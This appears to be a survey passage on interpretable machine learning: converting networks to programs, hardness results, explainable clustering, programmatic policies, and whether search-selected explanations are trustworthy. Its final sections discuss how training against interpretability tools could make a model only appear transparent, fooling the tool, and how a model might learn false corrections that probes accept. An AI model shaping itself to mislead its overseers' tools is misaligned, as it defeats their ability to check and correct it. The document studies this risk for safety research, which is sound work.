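In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies a learned curve, and the units add the results. The design comes from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from additions and continuous functions of one variable. For example, a network can multiply x and y using only sums and squares:

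x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) describes how to turn such a network into a formula. After training, the method removes weak connections, refines the remaining curves, and then replaces each suitable curve with a known function, such as a square or a logarithm. The paper uses this method to price bonds that insure against catastrophes, and people can check whether the formula makes financial sense.

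The replacement step is fragile because the usual method chooses a function for each curve separately, so small errors can combine as they pass through the network. The method in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) instead chooses functions in the context of the whole network, which reduced the median test error by up to 99.8%. Test error measures only the network's outputs, so this result doesn't establish exact recovery.

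### Converting a recurrent network into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, an early method for turning a trained network into a program automatically. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and store what they need to remember in a set of numbers called the hidden state. MIPS has four stages:

1. It looks for the smallest network that performs the task with 100% accuracy.
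2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS converts them to a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It converts the network into a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. To do this, it groups similar hidden states and labels each group with bits or whole numbers.
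4. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce those rules, partly with the symbolic regression program AI Feynman, and puts them into a Python loop.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four groups, one for each combination of the digit to output and the digit to carry. At each step, the network receives one bit from each number. The program that MIPS wrote adds these two bits and the previous carry using the usual method of addition by hand. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two are.

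MIPS uses a different method to decode whole numbers. If the hidden states are at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, it finds that the gaps are all multiples of 1.5. It can then rewrite the states as 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2 and work with the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The simplification stage makes programs easier to read. Before it, a program that adds the last five numbers in a list starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updates them with confusing formulas. The simplified program just stores the last five numbers and adds them.

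Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the Python program was always right in their tests. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest language models, solved 30 by writing code from examples. The researchers had already excluded tasks that the network failed to learn, so MIPS converted only about half of the networks that worked perfectly.

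Some conversions failed because the hidden states were too noisy to group correctly. Others failed because the network stored information in continuous values, as it did when finding the most common number in a list. The method for labelling bits also quickly becomes impractical as the number of bits grows, because it tries every possible assignment of labels to groups. There are 24 assignments for two bits, but about 2 × 10^13 for four.

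The researchers also used the verification language Dafny to prove that the binary addition program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof covers untested inputs, which makes it much stronger than a test score. However, it applies only to the program and doesn't guarantee that the original network would also be right on every input.

### Converting transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extended this kind of conversion to small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Their method can rewrite a transformer exactly as a RASP program if the step that rescales the transformer's activations can be replaced with a simpler calculation. The exact program is usually far too long to read, so the method removes parts that have little effect on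 the outputs and replaces others with standard operations.

The exact program for a four-layer transformer that finds the most common character in a string would have 16,201,616 lines. The method reduced it to three lines, which count how often each character appears and choose the most frequent.

Huang and colleagues accepted a program even if it disagreed with the transformer on up to 10% of test inputs. They trained the transformers on short inputs and tested them on longer ones. The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks where transformers handled the longer inputs, and failed on the other three. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, it worked on nine of the 14 where transformers handled the longer inputs, and on none of the other three.

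The researchers suggest that the remaining transformers used shortcuts that can't be written as short programs. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the method usually fails on the networks whose behaviour on new inputs is least reliable.

Language models are harder to convert because they learn many tasks at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts. Each table of weights W becomes approximately a sum:

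W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is the pattern to look for in the layer's input, and u is what to add to the layer's output when that pattern is present. The method found about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each piece of text.

Reproducing a model's outputs is not enough to show that such parts are real. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone could invent a separate part for every training example that gives the right output. These parts would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly but amount to a lookup table.

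They therefore trained the parts to pass a stricter test, in which an adversary can remove any combination of the parts that seem unnecessary. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple ablation would make both seem unnecessary. An adversary could expose the mistake by removing only one.

The results were mixed. When the model used only the parts identified as necessary, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversary with 20 steps to search for harmful removals caused moderate damage, but one with 320 steps changed the outputs drastically. The researchers argue that perfect resistance isn't necessary, because an adversary can exploit random noise, but they also say their parts should be more robust. In a small test, they edited one part's output pattern by hand, which changed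 the model's predictions of emoticons as intended.

For much larger models, researchers have mostly divided up the activations instead of the weights. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features, which ideally correspond to concepts. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, also using a small number of features. According to Gao and colleagues, researchers have used transcoders that span several layers to find circuits in commercial language models, but these transcoders don't fully explain why attention heads attend to some tokens more than others. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model performed only as well as GPT-4 would have after 10% of its training.

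Researchers rarely know the true parts of a large model, but Korznikov and colleagues already knew the neurons in their sparse transformer, so they could use it to check a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder. They gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The sparse autoencoder rebuilt the layer's output with an error of only about 4%, but its features matched the true neurons with an average similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder's error was 1% and its average similarity was 0.709.

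Transcoders can also misreport the order of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small logical network with a known structure. The transcoders could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs. Suppose a network first checks whether A and B are both true, then combines the result with C. An explanation that connects A, B and C directly to the answer could give the right output for every input. But it would omit the intermediate result, so it could not predict the effect of changing that result inside the network.

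## How much efficiency and accuracy do explicit methods give up?

Sparse transformers need far more computation than dense ones of similar ability, while some optimizers build an interaction graph as a by-product of their search. Methods that report structure therefore differ enormously in what they cost. They can also impose four different kinds of cost:

- Search: finding a solution takes more computation.
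- Accuracy: the best explicit solution of a given size scores worse than the best unrestricted one.
- Range: the method handles fewer kinds of problem.
- Reading: a person has to spend time working out what the report means.

The time needed to find a solution can differ greatly from the time needed to understand it. A small decision tree is quick to read but may take a computer hours to find. AlphaEvolve may find an excellent program that takes experts days to understand.

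### What the hardness proofs rule out

Finding the best explicit solution is often NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the problem's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proved this for symbolic regression by turning a known hard problem into a search for a formula. The hard problem is to decide whether copies of given whole numbers can add up to a target. With the numbers 6, 10 and 15, for example, a target of 31 is possible but 29 is not. The matching regression problem for 29 has one row of data, with x1 = 6, x2 = 10, x3 = 15 and y = 29, and its formulas can use only addition. A formula can fit perfectly only if copies of the three numbers can add up to 29. A fast method that always found the best formula would therefore solve the hard problem quickly.

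The proof still works if formulas can include an added constant. But its hard cases are very unlike scientific data, because they have only one or two rows, require a perfect fit and exclude multiplication. With multiplication and free constants, (29/6)·x1 would fit the row immediately. The proof also covers only the fit to the training data, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find a formula that predicts well. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by representing the whole space of formulas as a graph. Neither result conflicts with PySR's success on short equations, because both concern the worst case.

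*Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012; first appeared in 2003) showed that more data does not make the search for a Bayesian network easy. Finding the simplest correct network is NP-hard even for an algorithm that knows the exact probability distribution and gets an instant answer to any question about independence, and it remains NP-hard when each variable can have at most three parents. An earlier hardness proof had left the question open because it used a dataset with a single record.

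Chickering and colleagues' hard cases contain variables that the algorithm cannot observe. If some network matches the independencies among the observed variables exactly, and no variable in it has more than a known number of parents, a polynomial number of independence tests is enough to find it. They think these assumptions rarely hold in practice. Even a perfect search would not remove the errors that Olko and colleagues traced to limited data.

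Decision trees are sequences of simple tests that end in a prediction. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) cites a 1976 proof that finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, yet presents exact algorithms that take polynomial time. Both results can be true if the polynomial bound applies to trees of a fixed size. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about a million ways to choose the three tests of a two-level tree, but 10^14 for the seven tests of a three-level tree.

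Most software therefore builds trees greedily. It chooses the single test that best separates the outcomes, then repeats this within each branch. Suppose y is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and a third feature, x3, equals y 60% of the time whatever x1 and x2 are. If x1 and x2 are random, neither helps predict y on its own, so the greedy method tests x3 first. The two-level tree it builds is right only 60% of the time, while a tree that tests x1 and then x2 is always right.

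*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which greedy trees were 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal ones on average, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets. Exact methods can handle tens of features and shallow trees. The paper's method, SPLIT, tries every combination of tests near the top of the tree, completes the lower levels greedily, and then improves those levels. In the example above, it would try x1 first, find that x2 completes the tree perfectly, and keep that tree. SPLIT was more than 100 times faster than exact methods, with a negligible loss of performance.

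*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) reports that greedy trees don't catch up with optimal ones when given more data. But greedy trees can partly make up for poorly chosen tests by using more of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Trees from an optimal sparse method had far fewer nodes than greedy trees but took about 100 times as long to train. The greedy trees were slightly more accurate, so the main benefit of the extra computation was simpler trees.

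### A case where the price is a theorem

For most methods, researchers can only measure the loss of accuracy on particular datasets. In clustering, they have proved how large it can be.

Clustering divides data points into k groups, each with a centre. The k-medians cost is the total distance from the points to their centres, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. The k-means cost uses squared straight-line distances instead. Without restrictions, the boundary between two clusters can depend on a weighted combination of every feature, such as age, weight and height, which may be hard to interpret.

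An explainable clustering uses a threshold tree. As *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) defines it, each test compares one feature with a threshold, such as "age is at most 40", and each of the tree's k leaves is one cluster. The tree has only k − 1 tests, however many features the data have. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) introduced the price of explainability, which is the largest possible value, over all datasets, of

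cost of the best threshold tree / cost of the best unrestricted clustering.

Here is a small example with k = 2 and eight points:

- 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001
- 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110

The best unrestricted k-medians clustering puts each row in its own cluster, with centres at 0000 and 1111. Every point is at distance 1 from its centre, so the cost is 8. A threshold tree can make only one cut. If it tests the first bit, 1000 joins the cluster around 1111 and 0111 joins the cluster around 0000. Each of these two points is now at distance 3 from its centre, so the cost is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. Cutting on any other bit gives the same result, so requiring a threshold tree multiplies the cost by 1.5. Under k-means, the two clusterings have the same cost, 6.

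Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that the price for k-medians is at most

1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1).

The bound is 2 for two clusters, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. It is nearly the best possible, because on some datasets every threshold tree with k clusters provably has an objective value about ln k times that of the best unrestricted clustering.

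The bound comes from an algorithm that starts with an unrestricted clustering and makes random cuts until every centre has its own leaf. Suppose a point is at distance 1 from its own centre and at a large distance D from each of the others, and each centre lies in the direction of a different feature. Any cut that separates the point from a centre then separates it from only one, with probability proportional to that centre's distance. When m distant centres remain, the next such cut separates the point from its own centre with probability about 1/(mD). If it does, the point ends up at distance D, so this stage adds about D × 1/(mD) = 1/m to the expected cost. Adding up the stages from m = k − 1 down to 1 gives H. The hard part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement is worse.

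Using a tree can increase clustering error much more for k-means. In the worst case, the error is multiplied by a factor that grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k·ln ln k, and *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) still gives these as the known bounds. Finding the best tree for a particular dataset is also hard. Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for k-medians or k-means can guarantee a tree with less than about ½ ln k times the error of the best tree.

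The loss of accuracy is usually smaller on real data. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) cites experiments in which the ratio was close to 1 on several real datasets, and it proves better bounds for some kinds of data. More flexible trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but *SpEx* (2025) notes that they are arguably harder to explain.

### Do simple models lose accuracy on real data?

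Cynthia Rudin, whose rule lists Flint discussed, argues that simple models can usually match complex ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or income. The models she calls simple fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and they include carefully optimized decision trees.

Rudin's argument depends on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she reasoned that a large, varied Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which this can be proved. The main idea is that a large set has enough room around some of its complex models to include simpler functions that closely approximate them.

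In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why noisy data should produce large Rashomon sets. Noise makes complex models fit accidents in the training data, so they do worse on new data. Users then restrict the search to simpler models, and a larger share of these are about equally good. Noise also limits how much accuracy a complex model can gain. If chance affects an outcome so much that no model can be right more than 70% of the time, a simple rule that is right 68% of the time is at most two percentage points less accurate than any complex one.

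When Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. She also cites a credit-scoring model that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different kinds of model as a quick check. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

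Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. These problems have little noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, so complex models have more room to improve. Each input also means much less than a column in a table. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photo contains a chair, so a short tree of tests on single pixels is unlikely to work.

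Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and Mansour (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied which yes-or-no concepts small trees can approximate. They proved that there are only three possibilities. In the first, trees built from the chosen simple tests cannot approximate the concept to every desired accuracy. In the second, they can, but there is no general limit on how deep they must be. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution of data. So if there is a general guarantee that the required depth grows slowly with the desired accuracy, a fixed depth is enough.

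Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data, provided the simple models are flexible enough. Explainable boosting machines are additive models, which predict by adding up a separate curve for each feature, but they can also include interactions between pairs of features. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that these machines ranked above XGBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees, on a standard collection of regression datasets.

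Billa and colleagues used datasets from the same collection. Explainable boosting machines and PySR were the most accurate methods for predicting numbers, with no significant difference between them. PySR did relatively worse on larger datasets, apparently because it favored short formulas too strongly. For predicting categories, most methods performed similarly. The study included no black-box models, so it cannot show how much accuracy the interpretable methods gave up.

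Very simple models can do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven datasets using an F1 score averaged over the categories. Decision trees scored 1.5 to 19 points below XGBoost, and logistic regression 1.5 to 62 points below. Rudin would probably reply that linear models and unoptimized trees are too simple to show what interpretable models can do. The interpretable network introduced in *XNNTab* was at most 2 points behind XGBoost on six datasets and 6.4 points behind on the seventh.

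*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when many features interact at once. For example, if the outcome depends on whether an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, neither separate curves for each feature nor interactions between pairs will help.

The Rashomon argument also has a drawback for anyone who wants to learn about the problem. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that equally accurate models can differ in how much they rely on each variable, so the larger the Rashomon set, the more reason there is to doubt that any one simple model from it is faithful to the problem.

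### Programs and trees that choose actions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from rewards. The rule it uses to choose actions, called its policy, is usually a neural network, but it can be a decision tree or a short program, such as "if the car in front is too close, reverse and steer right". Several earlier studies found that programs performed better than neural networks in situations that hadn't come up in training.

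*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) re-examined those results. In a car-racing simulator, the original neural policies were faster than the programs on the training tracks, with laps of 54 seconds against 61 on one of them, but they crashed on all four new tracks. The researchers suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with half the reward for speed. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier training track, 76% completed one new track and 69% completed another. All four networks that learned the harder track completed both of its test tracks. But training was unreliable, and only 17 of 45 attempts produced a network that learned its training track.

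In a set of grid-world tasks, the programs had received information only about nearby cells, while some of the networks had received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local information as the programs, plus its own last action. After training on grids no larger than 12 × 12, the network got perfect scores on 100 × 100 grids in four of five tasks, compared with two of five for the programs.

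The parking results were mixed. When the space was tighter than in training, the neural policies' success rate fell from 86% to 18%, and the programs' from 26% to 16%. Two of the 30 learned programs solved all 100 test cases, but none of the 15 networks did.

The programs' clearest advantage was in a maze with few walls to follow. FunSearch wrote a breadth-first search, which explores the nearest cells first. It solved mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells, while the neural policies scored about 0.1 out of 1 on each. However, this was a single run of FunSearch, its language model had almost certainly seen breadth-first search before, and the program assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. The comparison is therefore uneven, but it shows that a program can generalize very well when the problem calls for a known algorithm.

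In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison by training about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural experts. These policies included trees, linear formulas and tiny neural networks. In the most successful methods, the small policy acted and the expert supplied the right action for each situation the policy reached.

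No type of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of score and simplicity in the video game Pong, while a small neural network did so in a spacecraft landing task. In the game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each situation, none of the small policies reached the target score. The trees came from a standard greedy method, so optimized trees might do better.

### The reader's time

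Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain Python and measured its simplicity in two ways. They used the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the code as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can differ greatly. A full tree with seven levels of tests contains 127 tests, but each decision uses only seven. By code size, a small neural network could be simpler than a tree.

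These measures are only substitutes for studies of people. Babbar and colleagues cite user studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a learned program schedules jobs using rules such as requiring a weighted sum of five features to exceed zero. The program is readable, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work. Such tests are needed because eight visible coefficients misled people in the apartment-price experiments.

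Shortening a policy after training can also make it easier to read. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokio (2026) simplify a decision-tree policy one edit at a time, rerun it after each edit, and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not become unacceptably worse.

### When explicit structure saves effort

Using structure can save computation when the problem has separable parts, as in the trap functions, or repeated ones, as in DreamCoder's list tasks. Learning the structure takes computation up front, so it is most worthwhile when ordinary search would fail or when many later problems share the same parts.

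A restricted form can also prevent overfitting. In the study by Billa and colleagues, PySR did especially well on small datasets, and the more complicated policies tested by Kohler and colleagues failed to solve Pong. Restricted forms are also easier to check. For small neural policies, the time needed to prove facts about their behaviour rose exponentially with the policies' complexity.

People can save effort by correcting the way a problem is set up. In Rudin's manhole project, engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team fix the data and refine the task. She credits this with making the final predictions more accurate.

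The table compares the main families of methods on the four costs:

| Method | Search | Accuracy | Range | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage learning | From no dedicated tests to about 500,000 evaluations for 1,000 variables | Usually little or none | Little help when nearly all variables interact | High for graphs with thousands of links |
| Symbolic regression | High; NP-hard in the worst case | Small on many tables | Rarely recovers long equations | Low for short formulas |
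| Causal discovery | NP-hard even with unlimited data | Predictions from causes alone can be worse | Struggles with hidden causes and weak or cancelling effects | Low for small graphs, but checking arrows may take experiments |
| Program libraries | High at first, lower if tasks share parts | Can improve | Needs suitable basic operations | Moderate; names can mislead |
| Programs evolved by language models | Up to tens of thousands of programs | Often none | Needs an automatic evaluator | Up to several days for experts |
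| Sparse transformers | 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models | Large for the same computation | Small models so far | About a day per circuit |
| Networks converted to programs | Extra search after training | Some programs only approximate the network | Mostly small networks with simple tasks | Low if the program is short |
| Sparse trees and additive models | About 100 times that of greedy trees for optimal ones | Often small on noisy tables | Poor for images and language | Low with few tests or curves |
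| Threshold trees for clustering | Low with random cuts; finding the best tree is NP-hard | Often small, but high in the worst case | Needs meaningful features | At most k − 1 tests |
| Programs and trees as policies | Often requires a neural expert first | Depends on the task | Small policies fail on some complex tasks | Low for one decision, higher for the whole policy |

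## Can a report be trusted when the search also selects the report?

An engineer who wants explicit structure could search for a solution and a report together, and keep the pairs that score well. Flint wanted every artifact to come with a simple and accurate story, and a joint search looks like a way to automate this. But the search selects only for score, and a convincing but false report may score as well as a true one.

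### The argument under Flint's essay

In the comments on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an artifact works because of the story that explains it or because of the evaluation that selected it. If an engineer chooses a thick beam because a theory predicts that a thin one would bend, the bridge stands partly because of the theory. A neural network, by contrast, works because training kept whatever scored well. Christiano argued that if a search looks for a model and a helpful story at the same time, the story still isn't the reason the model works, so it might make the model no safer than an explanation added afterwards would.

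Flint was unsure what it would mean for an artifact to work because of its story. An air conditioner would run without its instruction manual, which the manufacturer may have written last, but the manual is still useful if it describes the machine accurately.

This is a good objection to judging a story by its origin. MIPS extracted its Python program for binary addition after the network was trained, and the researchers still proved that the program adds correctly. But Christiano's distinction affects whether a success is evidence for the story. If the engineer's theory had been badly wrong, the bridge would probably have failed, so a standing bridge is some evidence for the theory. If a search attaches a story to a model that would have worked anyway, the model's success is no evidence for the story.

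Flint agreed that joint search would not work, for a different reason. Flint argued that a search over pairs of artifacts and stories involves no understanding of how the artifacts work, so it provides no way to tell whether a story is true. That is too strong as a general claim, because a program can test some stories. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, automatically tested their rules for single weights. But nobody has a test for whether an arbitrary story is true. Flint thought a joint search might work if someone could define precisely what makes a story true, but doubted that this was possible.

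Flint's alternative was to build the artifact and its story together, piece by piece. Small pieces are easier to check, but they still need checking. If each of 100 descriptions has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37%. LILO documented its functions one at a time, and some of its descriptions were still wrong.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that a method for explaining finished models can become part of training. *Transparency Trichotomy* defines the terms from Hubinger's earlier work. Transparency via inspection means examining a trained model, and transparency via training means rewarding the model for being transparent. In Hubinger's example, an overseer uses inspection tools to judge the model, and training then optimizes that judgement directly.

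This answers Flint's complaint that nothing in search favours comprehensible results. But the search can raise a model's score either by making the model more transparent or by changing it so that the tools misread it. One objection in the discussion of *Transparency Trichotomy* is that nobody knows which measure of understandability would rule out bad behaviour. It cites the attempt to train networks that a decision tree can approximate, which Flint had also found unhelpful.

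Hubinger later treated this as a separate problem. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) calls a tool "robust-to-training" if it still gives correct answers after developers train on its output. For example, if developers penalize a model whenever a tool detects that it cares about gold coins, the model would stop caring about them if the tool is robust, but might only stop appearing to care if the tool is weaker. Hubinger described progress on such tools at the time as "essentially nonexistent", and suggested studying each change that training makes to see whether it improves transparency or exploits a flaw in the tool.

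### How many accepted reports are wrong?

Suppose a search produces 1,000 pairs of solutions and reports, and 100 of the reports are accurate. A check accepts every accurate report and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones. It then accepts 100 accurate reports and 90 wrong ones, so 47% of the accepted reports are wrong.

In general, if a is the share of reports that are accurate and f is the share of wrong reports that pass, the share of accepted reports that are wrong is

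(1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f).

To bring the share of accepted reports that are wrong below 1% in the example, the check could pass only about one in 890 wrong reports. It would also help if more of the reports were accurate. If 900 of the 1,000 were accurate, the original check would accept 910 reports, only 10 of them wrong.

Choosing the best solution from the 190 accepted pairs doesn't make a wrong report less likely unless better solutions tend to have more accurate reports. If solution quality and report accuracy are unrelated, the chosen solution's report still has a 47% chance of being wrong.

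Repeating the same check may not help either. Suppose the search fills its next generation with copies of the 190 pairs. About 474 of the new 1,000 reports would be wrong, and all of the wrong ones would pass because they have the same features that let the originals pass.

Selecting for stronger approval can raise the share of wrong reports. Suppose reviewers also rate how clear and convincing the 190 reports are. A wrong report can leave out awkward exceptions that an accurate one may have to include. If 5 of the 100 accurate reports and 18 of the 90 wrong ones get the top rating, keeping only those leaves 23 reports, 78% of them wrong. The same step would lower the share of wrong reports if accurate reports were more likely than wrong ones to get the top rating, so the result depends on what the reviewers respond to.

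A search that learns from approval can also change what it proposes. If it finds a style of writing that gets half of all wrong reports past the check, then out of 1,000 reports the check will accept 450 wrong ones and 100 correct ones, so 82% of the accepted reports will be wrong. Earlier tests of the check would not reveal this problem, because nobody had yet optimized reports to pass it.

A second check with different weaknesses is much more useful. If it also passes every accurate report and a tenth of the wrong ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, only 9 of the 90 wrong reports will remain. About 8% of the accepted reports will be wrong. If both checks miss the same errors, all 90 could remain.

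### Descriptions that evolve with the code

In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) built a system that evolves programs together with descriptions of them. Each candidate consists of a Python function, a score and a few sentences explaining the main idea. At each step, the language model GPT-3.5 receives one or more earlier candidates and writes a new description, then new code. Depending on the prompt, its task is to produce a very different idea or to modify, tune or simplify an existing program.

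For online bin packing, the score depends only on how few bins the code uses. The selection process does not compare the description with the code. The descriptions still affect the search because they appear in later prompts, and including them improves the results. In three runs with both descriptions and code, the best programs used an average of 0.66% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 2.57% for code alone.

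This shows that the descriptions help the language model write better programs, but they could do so without being true. False subgoals also helped the synthesizer in experiments by Zenkner and colleagues.

The best bin-packing program contains a comment that appears to be false. Like c12 and c14, the program chooses the bin with the highest score. One line adds 0.8 to a bin's score if the space left after packing would be more than three times the item's size, and 0.3 otherwise. In the code printed in *Evolution of Heuristics*, the comment on this line is "hybrid adjustment term to penalize large bins". All bins have the same capacity, so "large" presumably means having a lot of free space. But the line adds 0.5 more to those bins' scores than to the others', which makes the program more likely to choose them. The formula that Herrmann and Pallez derived from the code contains the same bonus.

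The line can change the program's decision. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives, one bin has 40 units free, and an empty bin has 100:

| Free space | Score before the adjustment | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.24 | 0.3 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.8 | 2.59 |

The adjustment makes the program open a new bin instead of putting the item in the partly filled one, which is the opposite of what a reader who trusted the comment would expect. The bonus applies only to items smaller than a quarter of a bin, which make up about 15% of the items in the distribution used for the search.

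An earlier program from the same run included a "penalty for large bins", so the wording may have survived after the code changed. Swapping 0.8 and 0.3 would make the comment true. A search that tunes numbers could easily make the reverse swap without changing the comment, since the comment doesn't affect the score.

The separate description of the final program doesn't mention a penalty. It refers to a "weighted average" of several terms, although the code adds its terms without weights. These are small errors by an old language model, and one program doesn't show how common they are, but they are relevant to Christiano's question. The model writes each description before the code, so the description does help to produce the program. But the search selects only for good packing, so it can still keep false statements about the program.

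### Explanations written from an optimizer's log

An alternative is to keep the explanation out of the search. *xInv* (Memery, Denamganai and colleagues, 2025) makes an optimizer record what it does, then has a language model explain the record. In the paper's main example, the optimizer adjusts the route of a railway to reduce travel time and construction cost, while obstacles such as trees and ponds slow the train or add to the cost.

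At each step, the optimizer records events along the route, changes in time and cost, and movements of the points that control the route's shape. Functions that a specialist can define turn these numbers into phrases such as "Change in cost: moderate (negative)". The language model summarizes each step and combines the summaries into one explanation.

The optimizer never uses the explanation, so the search doesn't select for convincing explanations. The language model can still add claims that the record doesn't support. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 said that the faster route "deliberately" enters expensive areas. An optimizer that follows gradients doesn't deliberate, though the record can show that the route entered those areas and that the travel time fell.

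Memery and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped language models predict which of 12 obstacles would be most useful to remove. They found the correct answers by removing each obstacle in turn and, for questions about the optimized route, running the optimizer again. Every model did better than chance (about 8.5%). A short overall explanation worked about as well as the longer step-by-step versions.

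A strength of the test is that its answers come from removing obstacles, and a persuasive explanation can't change the result. But besides the explanation, the models received the positions of the obstacles and the route's control points, which could have been enough to beat chance. A fairer comparison would give another group of models the same information without the explanation.

### Training on what interpretability tools detect

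A third approach uses a report on a network's internal workings to decide how training should change the network. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes this in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) and calls it "intentional design". The company aims to find out what a model would learn from each training example, then choose which of those lessons to keep.

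In the essay's example, a model trains on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would improve the model's maths but also teach it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools divide the proposed change to the model into labelled parts, so that developers could keep the maths and reject the pirate style. Simply deleting the pirate part fails, because the model learns the style another way. The company therefore looks for methods that give the model an acceptable alternative. It calls this principle "not fighting backprop", where backprop is the procedure that calculates how each weight should change.

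The labels act as a report, and a wrong label could lead developers to keep the wrong lesson. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) raises the concern that optimizing against any interpretability technique eventually makes it less reliable. A reply to the post argues that choosing among labelled parts doesn't avoid this, because the optimization pressure moves to parts that nobody fully understands.

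The first large test gives some reason for optimism. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters. They trained probes to imitate the judgements of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check facts. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then rated the retraction or correction, and their ratings were part of the reward for further training.

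During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. The model being trained therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations unless it also changed what it wrote. It could still, in principle, learn to write false corrections that the frozen copy represented as true.

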